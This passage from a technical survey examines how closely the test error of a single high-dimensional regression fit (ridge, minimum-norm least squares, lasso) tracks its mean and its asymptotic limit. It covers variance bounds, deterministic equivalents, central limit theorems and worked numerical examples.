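The result requires p/n to approach a finite non-zero limit. The loss must be convex and smooth and grow no faster than a polynomial. The inputs must be distributed so that any convex function that changes no faster than its input stays close to its typical value. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition, and so do inputs with independent bounded features, including binary features. This part of the proof does not require independent features, but El Karoui's formula for the limit of ‖β̂‖ does.

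The theorem requires that no noise term exceed a power of log n, which is stricter than one might expect in robust statistics. El Karoui notes that slower-growing losses would tolerate heavier tails. The theorem also covers only the effect of fitting noise. With a penalty and non-zero true coefficients, the fit also shrinks the signal. The ridge calculation above includes both effects.

The rate is of limited use for a particular sample size because the power of the logarithm is unspecified. If the power were 4, for example, then even with a constant of 1 the bound on the variance at a million examples would be (log n)⁴/n ≈ 0.036, which allows a standard deviation of up to 0.19.

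### The Poincaré inequality

A random vector z satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant C if

Var(f(z)) ≤ C · E‖∇f(z)‖²

for every smooth function f. A function that changes slowly wherever z is likely to fall then has a small variance. Standard normal vectors satisfy the inequality with C = 1 in any dimension. For instance, the squared length of such a vector with p entries has gradient 2z, so its variance is at most 4p. The true variance is 2p. Since the mean is p, the relative spread is at most 2/√p.

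If n independent vectors each satisfy the inequality with constant C, the vector formed by joining them satisfies it with the same constant. One can therefore treat the training set as a single long vector, differentiate the test error with respect to every entry, and sum the squared derivatives. The inequality also accounts for variation within each example, whose features may depend on one another.

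For ridge regression the derivatives are short. Write d = β̂ − β, S = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ and, from here on, a = SΣd. If input xᵢ moves by a small vector h while its noise term stays fixed, β̂ moves by S(eᵢh − (d·h)xᵢ)/n. The gradient of the excess error with respect to xᵢ is therefore

2(eᵢa − (xᵢ·a)d)/n,

and the derivative with respect to the noise term εᵢ is 2(xᵢ·a)/n. The vector a now depends on xᵢ, so the independence argument is no longer available. Algebra takes its place. The matrix S is small in directions where the training inputs are large, and for any data whatever,

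Σᵢ (xᵢ·a)² ≤ n‖Σd‖²/λ.

One example may line up with a, but all n of them cannot do so strongly at once. Adding the squares gives

Var(excess error) ≤ (C/n) · E[‖Σd‖² · (8ē²/λ² + (8‖d‖² + 4)/λ)],

where ē² is the mean squared miss on the training set and C is large enough for both the inputs and the noise. The variance is again of order 1/n, this time with an explicit constant.

With 200 examples, 100 isotropic Gaussian features, |β| = σ = 1 and the penalty that minimizes expected error, λ = 0.5, the mean excess error is about 0.41. The bound puts the relative spread below 67%, while a large-n calculation gives a true value of about 14%. The bound is nearly five times too large, though still below 100%, and it falls to 6.7% with 20,000 examples and 10,000 features.

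This approach requires a stronger assumption about the data. Applied to f(z) = u·z, the inequality implies that the inputs have variance at most C in every direction. If all features share a strong common factor, C must grow with p. The inequality also rules out heavy tails, because it forces the tails of every projection u·z to fall off at least exponentially. It rules out yes/no features too, because a smooth function can rise from 0 to 1 between the two possible values and be flat at both, so that it has positive variance but zero gradient wherever the data fall. El Karoui's condition avoids this problem because it applies only to convex functions.

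Louart (2026), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, uses a Poincaré inequality to treat a broad class of estimators. They minimise an average loss (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ·θ) plus a penalty, with p at most proportional to n. The inputs must be independent and satisfy the inequality with a common constant, and their means must be bounded. They need not be Gaussian or identically distributed, and their features may be correlated. The loss must be smooth, with curvature bounded above and away from zero, and the penalty must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Under these conditions, every fixed vector u satisfies

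Var(u·θ̂) ≤ constant · ‖u‖²/n.

This bounds the variation in the prediction at one fixed input u. On its own, it does not imply that the test error concentrates, because the test error adds up squared coefficient errors in all directions. Suppose the coefficient error has a uniformly random direction in p dimensions, and its squared length is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its component along any fixed unit vector then has variance 2/p, which is of order 1/n when p is proportional to n. But with isotropic features the excess error equals this squared length, so it is 1 for half of the training sets and 3 for the other half, however large n and p are.

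A more general bound in the same paper rules out this possibility. For any smooth function f of the fitted coefficients θ̂, the variance of f(θ̂) is at most of order 1/n times the squared typical length of the gradient of f at θ̂. The excess error is a quadratic function of the coefficients, with gradient 2Σ(θ̂ − β), and Louart also proves that the length of θ̂ has bounded moments. So if Σ and β are bounded, the variance of the excess error is at most of order 1/n too. The bound does not directly cover linear regression with noisy labels, because it assumes that the loss depends on each example only through xᵢ·θ. The ridge calculation above uses the same method and includes the label noise.

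### What happens as the penalty shrinks

All the bounds so far for penalised fits have λ in the denominator. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, track this dependence on λ. In random-feature regression, a fixed map, such as an untrained neural network, turns each input into p features, and ridge regression fits only the final linear layer. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images with some pixels masked. Without augmentation, the method is ordinary ridge regression on the transformed inputs.

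Let G be the test error of one fitted model, including the label noise, and let θ* be the true coefficients. The paper shows that |G − E G| is at most of order

(1 + λ²)/(λ^(5/2) √n) + ‖θ*‖(1 + √λ)/(λ^(3/2) √n).

The precise statement multiplies the bound by n^ε, for any ε > 0. The probability of exceeding this larger bound falls faster than any power of 1/n. This controls rare training sets far better than a variance of order 1/n does, since Chebyshev's inequality turns that variance into a probability of order 1/n at best.

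The result assumes independent, identically distributed examples with mean zero, and p at most proportional to n. The labels are a linear function of some features of the input, not necessarily those in the model, plus noise with Gaussian-like tails. The feature maps change at a bounded rate. The proof also assumes that any function of the input that changes at a bounded rate has Gaussian-like tails, although the theorem doesn't list this condition. If there is augmentation, its average effect and its variability must also change smoothly with the data.

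The proof treats G as a function of the entire data matrix. The largest singular value of this matrix is of order √n, except with exponentially small probability. When it is, the main components of G change at a rate of at most about λ^(−3/2)/√n. The proof must then recover the quadratic part of the error by differentiating one of these components, which adds a factor of 1/λ and so raises the exponent of 1/λ from 3/2 to 5/2.

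To see what the exponent means in practice, set ‖θ*‖ = 1 and ignore both the unspecified constant and the factor n^ε.

| Penalty λ | Bound at n = 100,000 | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 13 million |
| 0.01 | 320 | about 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

When the penalty λ is small, reducing it tenfold multiplies the bound by about 316, and offsetting that increase takes 100,000 times as many examples. The bound goes to zero only if λ shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/5), so it gives no information about a fit without a penalty.

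Some of this growth is real, because the unpenalised error has an infinite mean at p = n, so no bound for all ratios p/n could stay finite as λ goes to zero. But much of it comes from the method of proof. The Poincaré calculation for ridge regression gives a standard deviation that grows no faster than λ^(−3/2), even if the coefficient vector is as long as the penalty allows. Morisset and colleagues also tested predicting a missing patch in images of handwritten digits from the 759 visible pixels, with λ = 0.001 and at most 60,000 training images. Their bound would be above 100,000 for pixel values between 0 and 1, yet the measured errors nearly coincide with the theoretical prediction.

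The bounds are so pessimistic because they treat λ as the only thing that keeps the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n + λI away from zero. When n is well above p, the data do this too. With isotropic Gaussian features and p = n/2, the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, λ_min, is about (1 − √½)², or 0.086. For losses whose curvature is at least some c > 0, El Karoui uses this to replace 1/τ in the stability bound with 1/(c·λ_min + τ). Near p = n, λ_min approaches zero, so only the penalty keeps the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n + λI away from zero.

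### A bound with explicit constants

Belkin and colleagues give a bound for unpenalised least squares with isotropic Gaussian inputs that leaves no constant unspecified. Their Theorem 2 takes a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. When the model includes all relevant features and α = p/n is below 1, the theorem places the error between

σ²(1 + ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε)) · p/(n − p + 1)) and σ²(1 + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · p/(n − p + 1)),

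with probability at least 1 − A − B − D, where

- A = 2 exp(−pε⁴(√(1/α) − 1)² / (24((2 − ε)√(1/α) + ε)²))
- B = 2 exp(−p(1 − ε)²(√(1/α) − 1)²/2)
- D = 2p exp(−p(1/α − 1)ε²/24).

The theorem as printed applies the interval to ‖β − β̂‖², the squared error in the coefficients. This cannot be right, because both endpoints are too high by σ². With 200 examples, 100 features and ε = 0.1, the printed interval runs from 1.81σ² to 2.21σ², while the mean squared coefficient error is 1.01σ². The proof bounds the coefficient error without the extra σ², so the printed interval is for the total test error, σ² + ‖β − β̂‖². For the excess error, ‖β − β̂‖², the interval in this example is 0.81σ² to 1.21σ².

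At these values, A is 2.00, B is 0.002 and D is 192, so the guaranteed probability is about −193 and the bound is vacuous. Under the exact F distribution, about 68% of training sets fall inside the interval, as expected from a relative spread of about 20%. A wider tolerance does not help, because A alone stays above 1.7 for every ε below 1. A companion result in the same paper computes the interval from a chosen confidence level, but it requires a denominator that is negative at this size, for every confidence level, to be positive.

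D is large because the proof uses a union bound. It controls the trace of an inverse matrix by controlling each of the matrix's p diagonal entries, and adds up the p failure probabilities as if no two entries ever failed together. It also doesn't use the averaging that makes the trace more stable than any single entry. The term A is loose for a different reason. The proof bounds the effect of the noise through the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of X, which is a worst case over directions. This puts ε⁴ in the exponent where a sharp bound would have ε². With a tolerance of 0.1, that difference alone multiplies the number of examples needed by 100.

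If p is half of n and ε is 0.1, the guaranteed probability first becomes positive at about 15 million examples and reaches 95% at about 80 million. Under the exact distribution, about 760 examples are enough for 95%.

The theorem still proves that the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially as n and p grow at a fixed ratio below 1. Bounds of this kind are good evidence that the error concentrates and of how fast, but they seldom give a usable error bar for one experiment. The Efron–Stein bound of 45% for the same 200 examples and 100 features shows that a general inequality need not be very loose in itself, but the bound was that close only because formulas for large Gaussian matrices gave the size of every term.

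## Limits that a single large run approaches

General variance bounds show that the test error of a large ridge fit stays close to its mean, but they don't give the mean's value. That value comes from a deterministic equivalent, a non-random formula that uses n, the penalty λ, the noise variance, the true coefficients and the covariance of the inputs to calculate what the test error approaches as the problem grows. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2024) gives a version that covers very uneven covariances and even infinitely many features.

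### The ridge formula

Choose the feature axes along the principal directions of Σ, so that the features are uncorrelated. Let sᵢ be the variance of feature i and βᵢ its true coefficient. The formula replaces λ with a larger number λ*, the effective penalty, which solves

n(1 − λ/λ*) = df₁, where df₁ = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*).

As λ* grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is only one solution. Two more sums are needed:

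- df₂ = Σᵢ sᵢ²/(sᵢ + λ*)²
- L = Σᵢ βᵢ²sᵢ · λ*²/(sᵢ + λ*)².

Both df₁ and df₂ are effective dimensions. A feature whose variance is far above λ* adds nearly 1 to each, and a feature whose variance is far below λ* adds almost nothing. L is the signal that the fit loses by shrinking its coefficients. The formula for the excess error is then

σ² · df₂/(n − df₂) + L · n/(n − df₂),

and adding the noise variance gives a compact expression for the total:

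test error ≈ (σ² + L)/(1 − df₂/n).

The effective penalty comes out of the leave-one-out algebra for ridge regression. With S = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ and hᵢ = xᵢᵀS₋ᵢxᵢ/n as before, multiplying S by its own inverse gives

I = λS + (1/n) Σᵢ S₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ/(1 + hᵢ).

Since xᵢ is independent of S₋ᵢ, every hᵢ is close to the same number h = Tr(ΣS)/n when p is large, and the products xᵢxᵢᵀ average out to Σ. So I ≈ S(λI + Σ/(1 + h)), or S ≈ (1 + h)(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹ with λ* = (1 + h)λ. Substituting this into the definition of h gives h = (1 + h)df₁/n, which is the equation for λ*. The approximation holds for traces and for products with fixed vectors, even when p is comparable to n and the sample covariance is therefore not close to Σ.

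Cheng and Montanari also describe a simpler problem with the same expected error. In it, an analyst observes each √sᵢβᵢ directly, with independent Gaussian noise of variance ω²/n, and estimates it by multiplying the observation by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*). The expected squared error is L + ω²df₂/n. In the regression, an error in one feature's coefficient disturbs the estimates of all the others, so ω² has to include the excess error as well as σ². Solving ω² = σ² + L + ω²df₂/n for ω² gives the formula for the test error.

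The simpler problem reproduces the mean of the test error but not its spread. For ordinary least squares with 200 examples and 100 isotropic features, it gives a relative spread of √(2/100), or 14%, while the exact distribution gives 20%. The two differ because ω² varies from one training set to the next.

With no penalty (λ = 0) and p < n, λ* is zero and df₂ equals p, so the formula gives an excess error of σ²p/(n − p), which is close to the exact mean for Gaussian data. When p > n, λ* is positive even though λ is zero.

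### A covariance with two groups of features

Take 1,000 examples and 4,200 features. One hundred features are strong, with variance 9, and 4,100 are weak, with variance 1/9. The noise variance is 1. The strong features together contribute 4 to the variance of the labels and the weak ones 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the effective penalty is exactly 1:

| | Strong features | Weak features | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
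| Number | 100 | 4,100 | 4,200 |
| sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Contribution to df₁ | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Contribution to df₂ | 81 | 41 | 122 |
| Signal variance | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Lost signal L | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.121 |

The value λ* = 1 is correct because n(1 − 0.5/1) = 500, which equals df₁. The test error is therefore about 1.121/(1 − 0.122) = 1.28, compared with 5.1 for always predicting zero. Measured by variance, the fit loses 1% of the strong signal and 81% of the weak signal. Label noise adds as much test error as it would in ordinary least squares with 122 features.

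Setting λ to zero makes the model interpolate its training data. The effective penalty then falls only to 0.39, df₂ increases to 291, and the test error rises to about 1.51. This rise is far from disastrous because the weak features act as a penalty on the strong ones.

### Why effective dimension matters more than the number of features

Suppose a group of features has variances far below λ*, with sum T. Each contributes about sᵢ/λ* to df₁, so the group contributes T/λ*, and the equation for λ* becomes

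n(1 − (λ + T/n)/λ*) = df₁ of the remaining features.

The group of weak features has the same effect as adding T/n to the penalty. The fit loses nearly all of the group's signal, which then acts as label noise. In the example, T/n is 0.46, so dropping all 4,100 weak features is offset by raising λ from 0.5 to 0.96 and adding 0.1 to the noise variance. This gives a test error of 1.24, compared with 1.28 when the features are kept. The match is rough because the weak features' variance of 1/9 is not very far below 1.

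Adding features can even lower the effective dimension. Hastie and colleagues study a model in which d hidden variables determine the label, and each observed feature is a mixture of the hidden variables plus its own noise. The covariance again has two groups of eigenvalues, with d equal to 1 + p/d and the rest equal to 1. Take 20 hidden variables, 400 examples, labels that depend on the hidden variables without noise, and a signal variance of 1. For the minimum-norm fit, the formula gives:

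| Features p | Effective dimension df₂ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 321 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 92 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 55 | 0.008 |

More features reveal the hidden variables more accurately, and they also spread the fitted noise over more directions that hardly affect predictions.

An infinite feature set poses no special difficulty as long as the variances have a finite sum. For sᵢ = 1/i² and λ = 4.93/n², Cheng and Montanari's limit for power-law variances gives df₁ of about n/2 and df₂ of about n/4, so the noise part of the error approaches σ²/3. With 1,000 examples, this infinite set adds as much fitted noise as 250 ordinary features. The noise part does not shrink with more data, because λ falls so quickly that the effective dimension grows in proportion to n. If the variances decay more slowly, as 1/(i(1 + log i)²), and λ = 1/(n log n), the noise part does go to zero, but only as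 σ²/(2 log n), which is about 7% of σ² at a thousand examples and 4% at a million.

Effective dimension also affects how much the error varies, because features with almost no weight in the fit do not help average out fluctuations. For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples, five features with variance 1, and 10,000 features with variance one millionth. If the five strong features carry all the signal, |β| = σ = 1, and λ = 0.001, then df₂ is almost exactly 5. The relative spread of the excess error is about 63%, the same as for the earlier five-feature model, even though p is 10,005. A large p therefore does not guarantee that one run will estimate the mean excess error precisely.

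### What the theorems guarantee

Dobriban and Wager, in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, prove that the test error of ridge regression with a fixed λ > 0 converges almost surely to a limit. If an analyst drew one training set for each of a sequence of ever larger problems, the errors would approach that limit with probability one. The theorem assumes that p/n approaches a constant and that the inputs have the form Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent and identically distributed with bounded twelfth moments. It also assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ stay bounded and that their distribution converges.

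The theorem averages over label noise and over random true coefficients with no preferred direction. For the penalty λ that minimises the limiting error, the limit equals λ*/λ when the noise variance is 1. With half as many isotropic features as examples and |β| = 1, the best λ is 0.5 and λ* is 0.71, so the test error is 1.41.

Almost-sure convergence gives no information about any particular sample size. Dobriban and Wager partly address this with simulations on problems as small as 16 features or 20 examples, and the formula matches the measured errors well. But each measured error is an average over at least 100 training sets, so the match is evidence about the mean rather than about one run.

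Hastie and colleagues keep β fixed and bound the distance from the formula at finite n. For any power D, their bounds hold with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D), where C depends on D and on the limits placed on the data. If D is above 1, the failure probabilities have a finite sum over n, so with probability one the bounds fail for only finitely many n. Bounds that shrink to zero as n grows therefore also imply almost-sure convergence.

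For ridge regression, the bounds are of order 1/(λ√n) for the error due to lost signal and 1/(λ²√n) for the error due to noise, up to a factor of n^(ε/2) for arbitrarily small ε > 0. For minimum-norm least squares, they are of order n^(−1/7). Even with C = 1, this is 0.37 at a thousand examples and reaches 0.1 only at ten million. The true rate is conjectured to be 1/√n. Both results assume that p/n stays bounded above and below and that z has independent entries with all moments bounded. The minimum-norm result also requires p/n to stay away from 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to stay away from zero.

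These bounds are additive, so they are not very informative when the excess error is small. In the hidden-variable example with 4,000 features, the excess is 0.003, while 1/√n is 0.05. Cheng and Montanari instead bound the error as a fraction of the predicted value, and they do not need p to be proportional to n. They require that, for every k up to n, the eigenvalues from the kth onwards add up to at most d_Σ times the kth. When the eigenvalues decay as a power law and λ/λ* stays away from 0 and 1, the formula is accurate for the noise part if d_Σ grows more slowly than about n^(4/3), and for the signal part if it grows more slowly than about n^(7/6).

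The vector z must have either independent entries with Gaussian-like tails or the concentration property for convex functions that El Karoui uses. β must also lie mostly in high-variance directions, so that Σβᵢ²/sᵢ is finite. Cheng and Montanari regard the condition on β as an artefact of the proof.

| Result | Fit | Kind of error bound | Rate, up to logarithms and tiny powers of n |
|---|---|---|---|
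| Dobriban and Wager | ridge | none; almost-sure limit | none |
| Hastie and colleagues | ridge | additive | n^(−1/2) |
| Hastie and colleagues | minimum-norm, p > n | additive | n^(−1/7) |
| Cheng and Montanari | ridge, p proportional to n | relative | n^(−1) for noise, n^(−1/2) for signal |
| Cheng and Montanari | minimum-norm, p > n | relative | n^(−1/14) for noise, n^(−1/28) for signal |
| Cheng and Montanari | least squares, p < n | relative | n^(−1/5) |

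Every row concerns the error averaged over label noise. With this averaging, the noise part fluctuates only at order 1/n, because the eigenvalues of a large random matrix are dependent in a way that makes their averages vary far less than averages of independent numbers. The actual label noise in a single training set adds fluctuations of order 1/√n.

The logarithms also matter in practice, because the ridge bound for the noise part contains (log n)⁸/n, which drops below 1 only at about 200 billion examples. As with the general variance bounds, simulations are much more encouraging. Cheng and Montanari drew 20 training sets at each of several sample sizes, fitted minimum-norm least squares, and plotted the median error and the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile. The errors stayed close to the formula, even for covariances that their theorems do not cover. These errors were also averaged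 over the noise, so the plotted range is narrower than the range of single runs.

Noskov, Puchkin and Spokoiny (2025), in *Dimension-free bounds in high-dimensional linear regression via error-in-operator approach*, bound the excess error of one fitted model without averaging over its label noise. Their estimator is not ridge regression. It adjusts an estimate of the covariance while fitting the coefficients, with a second penalty that holds the estimate near the sample covariance. With probability at least 1 − 8δ, the square root of the excess error is at most the sum of a term for lost signal, a small remainder, and a noise term of order

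√((k + r₄ + log(4/δ))/n).

Here k is the number of eigenvalues of Σ that are at least √(2λ), and r₄ is the sum of the fourth powers of the remaining eigenvalues, divided by the largest of those powers. The sum k + r₄ is another effective dimension, and the raw p does not appear. The noise may depend on the inputs, provided its mean given the input is zero.

However, this is only an upper bound. It rules out a very bad run, but two runs could both satisfy it and still differ greatly. Its conditions also require many examples, more than 400,000 if Tr(Σ) divided by the largest eigenvalue is 100, as with 100 isotropic features. Noskov and colleagues work in a regime where λ* hardly differs from λ, whereas Cheng and Montanari focus on cases where they differ substantially.

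### The lasso and other convex penalties

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the sum of their squares, which sets many of them exactly to zero. Unlike ridge regression, it has no closed formula, so the same matrix algebra can't be used. In *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016) instead compare two optimisation problems, using an extension of an inequality that Gordon proved in 1988.

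Ordinary least squares with isotropic Gaussian inputs shows how it works. Write e = b − β for the error of a candidate coefficient vector b. Least squares minimises the length of ε − Xe, which is the same as minimising over e the largest value of

u·ε − uᵀXe

over vectors u of length at most 1. The comparison replaces the random matrix term uᵀXe with |e|(g·u) + |u|(h·e), where g and h are independent vectors of n and p standard normal variables. For a fixed length |e| = a, the best direction for e is along h, which leaves

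|ε − ag| − a|h| ≈ √n · √(σ² + a²) − a√p.

This is smallest at a² = σ²p/(n − p), the limit already found for ordinary least squares. The problem now depends on the lengths of a few random vectors with many entries instead of a matrix of np random numbers, and those lengths hardly vary from one draw to the next.

When both the loss and the penalty are convex, the minimum of the original problem concentrates at the same value as the minimum of the simplified problem. To locate the minimiser, one repeats the comparison using only vectors whose error differs from the predicted value by more than some tolerance. If the minimum over these vectors is clearly higher than the overall minimum, the fitted coefficients cannot be among them. For the lasso, the simplified problem contains a sum over the coefficients, which one can replace with an average using the law of large numbers.

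The main theorem of Thrampoulidis and colleagues covers general convex losses and penalties when p/n tends to a constant and the entries of X are independent Gaussian variables. With each feature scaled to variance 1/p, it shows that the excess error, |β̂ − β|²/p, converges in probability to a fixed number. This number comes from an optimisation over four scalars, and the theorem requires it to be the unique solution. The convergence holds over random draws of the inputs, the label noise and the true coefficients, without averaging over any of them.

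The theorem guarantees that, for any fixed tolerance, the probability that the excess error from one draw differs from the limit by more than that tolerance tends to zero. It gives no rate of convergence, but in the paper's simulations the limit is accurate for dimensions of a few hundred and sometimes a few tens. The theorem also allows noise without finite variance if the loss grows slowly enough, as absolute error does. The excess error then converges even though the total squared test error is infinite.

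### From one run to its mean, from the mean to the limit

For ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty, the Efron–Stein and Poincaré arguments show that the test error of one run is close to its mean, because they bound the variance with label noise included. A theorem about noise-averaged error does not show this by itself.

The mean may also differ from the limit. For ordinary least squares with Gaussian data, 200 examples and 100 features, the mean excess error is 1.01σ² and the limit is σ². This 1% difference is small compared with the relative spread of 20%, and it shrinks like 1/n, faster than the spread, which shrinks like 1/√n.

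For ridge regression, the mean of the noise-averaged error must converge whenever the error itself does in the proportional regime. No draw of the inputs can push this error above

s₁|β|² + σ²Tr(Σ)/(4λn),

where s₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. In the example with two groups of features, the ceiling is 12.8, so training sets with a combined probability of one in a million can change the mean by at most 0.000013.

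Without a penalty there is no such ceiling, and the mean error can be infinite at every sample size even when p is well away from n and the error converges. For example, let every entry of X be ±c·e^(−1/U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1, the sign is random, and c makes the variance equal to 1. The entries are independent, bounded and symmetric, so when p/n tends to γ below 1, the noise-averaged error still converges almost surely to the least-squares limit that Hastie and colleagues report, σ²γ/(1 − γ).

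Now look at the first column of X. The error is at least σ² divided by the column's squared length. A single entry is smaller than ct in size with probability 1/log(1/t), for t below 1/e, so all n entries are that small with probability (1/log(1/t))ⁿ. When they are, the error is at least σ²/(nc²t²). The mean is therefore at least

(σ²/(nc²t²)) · (1/log(1/t))ⁿ

for every small t. For any fixed n, this grows without bound as t goes to zero, because 1/t² outgrows every power of log(1/t).

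With 1,000 examples, the probability that every entry in the column is below c·e^(−10) is 10^(−1000), so no simulation will produce such a training set. The expected test error is infinite, but one run is still a very good guide to the next million runs, and their average will look stable.

### When the model is wrong

Even when the test error of a single run is close to both its mean and its limit, an analyst who assumes the wrong model can calculate the wrong limit. Suppose the labels depend on many independent Gaussian features with a total signal variance of 1, but the analyst has measured only 500 of them, which account for half of that variance. The training set has 1,000 examples, and the noise variance is 0.01. If the analyst assumes that no other features affect the labels, the predicted total test error is 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02. But the missing features again act as label noise,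 with variance 0.5, so the true value is (0.01 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.02.

Test errors from different training sets have a relative spread of only about 4.5% here, so a single run measured on plenty of new data would show that the prediction is wrong by a factor of about 50. Repeating the run would confirm the measured value but would not show which features were missing.

If the measured and missing features are jointly Gaussian, the formula still works after a correction. Hastie and colleagues show that the coefficients on the measured features absorb whatever part of the missing signal is linearly predictable from those features, and the rest becomes independent noise. Without joint Gaussianity, the rest can depend on the measured inputs, which violates the ridge theorems' assumption that the noise is independent of them.

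The formula can also hold when the features are nonlinear. Hastie and colleagues pass Gaussian inputs through a random one-layer neural network and regress on its outputs. The outputs are not independent, but if the network's activation function has no constant or linear part, the limiting error is the same as for independent features. Their proof averages over the direction of β and takes the penalty to zero only after n and p have gone to infinity.

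Using a linear model to approximate a neural network whose weights all change during training introduces another source of error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that the two make nearly the same predictions if the network can fit its data while its weights barely move from their starting values. If the weights must move further, the formula may be accurate for the linear model and still give the wrong error for the network.

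## Central limit theorems for the test error

A deterministic equivalent gives the value that the test error approaches, which Dobriban and Wager call its "first order behavior" in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*. A central limit theorem gives the rate at which deviations from that value shrink, and shows that after rescaling they follow a normal distribution with a known mean and variance.

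An analyst can use a central limit theorem to put an error bar on the test error. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality allows the test error to fall more than two standard deviations from its mean for up to a quarter of training sets. If the test error is normally distributed, this happens for about 5% of them.

### The error as a sum over eigenvalues

For least squares with p below n, write X = ZΣ^(1/2), where the entries of Z are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The covariance cancels, as it did for Gaussian data, and the noise-averaged error is σ²Tr((ZᵀZ)⁻¹). The trace of an inverse matrix is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, so

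noise-averaged error = (σ²/n)(1/s₁ + … + 1/s_p),

where s₁, …, s_p are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ/n.

When n = 2p, the sum of the reciprocals of these eigenvalues has a relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 2/p, or 2% with 100 features. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from their limiting distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, each reciprocal would have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so the relative spread of the sum would be 1/√p, or 10%. With 10,000 features, the relative spread is about 0.02%, compared with 1% for independent draws.

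The same contrast holds for other smooth functions of the eigenvalues. *The Central Limit Theorem for Linear Eigenvalue Statistics* (2013) points out that the variance of a sum over n independent variables grows in proportion to n, while the variance of a sum over the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix stays bounded.

O'Rourke and Soshnikov (2013), in *Partial Linear Eigenvalue Statistics for Wigner and Sample Covariance Random Matrices*, attribute the small variance to cancellation between the terms and to the rigidity of the eigenvalues, which each stay close to a fixed position. For symmetric n × n matrices with independent entries, they show that eigenvalues in the middle of the range stay within about 1/n of their positions, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. By comparison, the middle values of n sorted independent draws would move by about 1/√n.

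Their main results concern what happens when some eigenvalues are missing from the sum. Take a sample covariance matrix with p = n and leave out k eigenvalues at random. If k and n − k both grow, the variance of the remaining sum is about k(n − k)/n times the variance of a single term. This is also the variance of a random sample, drawn without replacement, from a fixed list of n numbers. Leaving out half of the eigenvalues therefore gives a variance of n/4 times that of one term, and the large fluctuations of independent sums return. (The result requires a function without abrupt changes, so it doesn't cover the reciprocal at p = n, where some eigenvalues approach zero.)

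Bai and Silverstein (2004) proved the standard theorem for the full sum in the proportional regime, in *CLT for linear spectral statistics of large-dimensional sample covariance matrices*. The average of a smooth function over the eigenvalues deviates from its limit by order 1/n, and the deviations are asymptotically normal if the entries of Z are real and have a fourth moment of 3, the same as a standard normal variable.

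### Fewer features than examples

Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, turn this into a theorem about regression. Let γ = p/n and let ν₄ be the fourth moment of the entries of Z, which must be finite. The eigenvalues of Σ must stay above a fixed positive number. If γ tends to a limit below 1, then

p · (noise-averaged error − σ²γ/(1 − γ))

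converges to a normal distribution with

- mean σ²γ²(1/(1 − γ)² + (ν₄ − 3)/(1 − γ))
- variance σ⁴γ³(2/(1 − γ)⁴ + (ν₄ − 3)/(1 − γ)²).

The noise-averaged error therefore deviates from its limit by order 1/p. The normal distribution generally has a nonzero mean, so the formula σ²γ/(1 − γ) is off by an amount of the same order as the spread.

The fourth moment ν₄ matters because the eigenvalues depend on the squared entries of Z, and a squared entry has variance ν₄ − 1. With 200 examples, 100 features and Gaussian inputs, the standard deviation of the noise-averaged error is 0.020σ². It falls to 0.017σ² for features that take only the values +1 and −1 (ν₄ = 1) and rises to 0.023σ² for rescaled Student-t features with six degrees of freedom (ν₄ = 6).

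A normal limit does not constrain the test error on very rare training sets. For example, the bounded inputs of the form ±c·e^(−1/U) satisfy all of this theorem's conditions, but they make the expected test error infinite at every sample size.

Li, Xie and Wang checked their 95% intervals by simulation, with Gaussian inputs, γ = 2/3 and 1000 repetitions at each size. The intervals contained the noise-averaged error in 93.1% of repetitions with 100 features, 93.9% with 200 and 95.2% with 400. Each percentage has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so only the first is clearly below 95%. This is probably because, with 100 features and 150 examples, the exact standard deviation for Gaussian inputs is about 5% larger than the one in the theorem. Histograms from simulations with gamma and Student-t inputs also approached the normal curve.

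### More features than examples

When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm fit also loses part of the signal, and this part varies more. For isotropic inputs and a fixed β, Li, Xie and Wang show that

√p · (noise-averaged error − |β|²(1 − 1/γ) − σ²/(γ − 1))

converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2|β|⁴(γ − 1)/γ². The deviations are of order 1/√p instead of 1/p.

The lost signal is βᵀΠβ, where Π projects onto the directions orthogonal to every training input. Π always has p − n eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the lost signal varies only with the orientation of the eigenvectors relative to β, which rigidity does not limit. Averaging over a β with no preferred direction removes this variation, and Li, Xie and Wang prove that the deviations of the averaged error are again of order 1/p. They suggest that the averaging may "partially offset the curse of dimensionality",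 but β stays the same when an analyst redraws the training set, so the averaged result does not describe how much the analyst's test error would vary.

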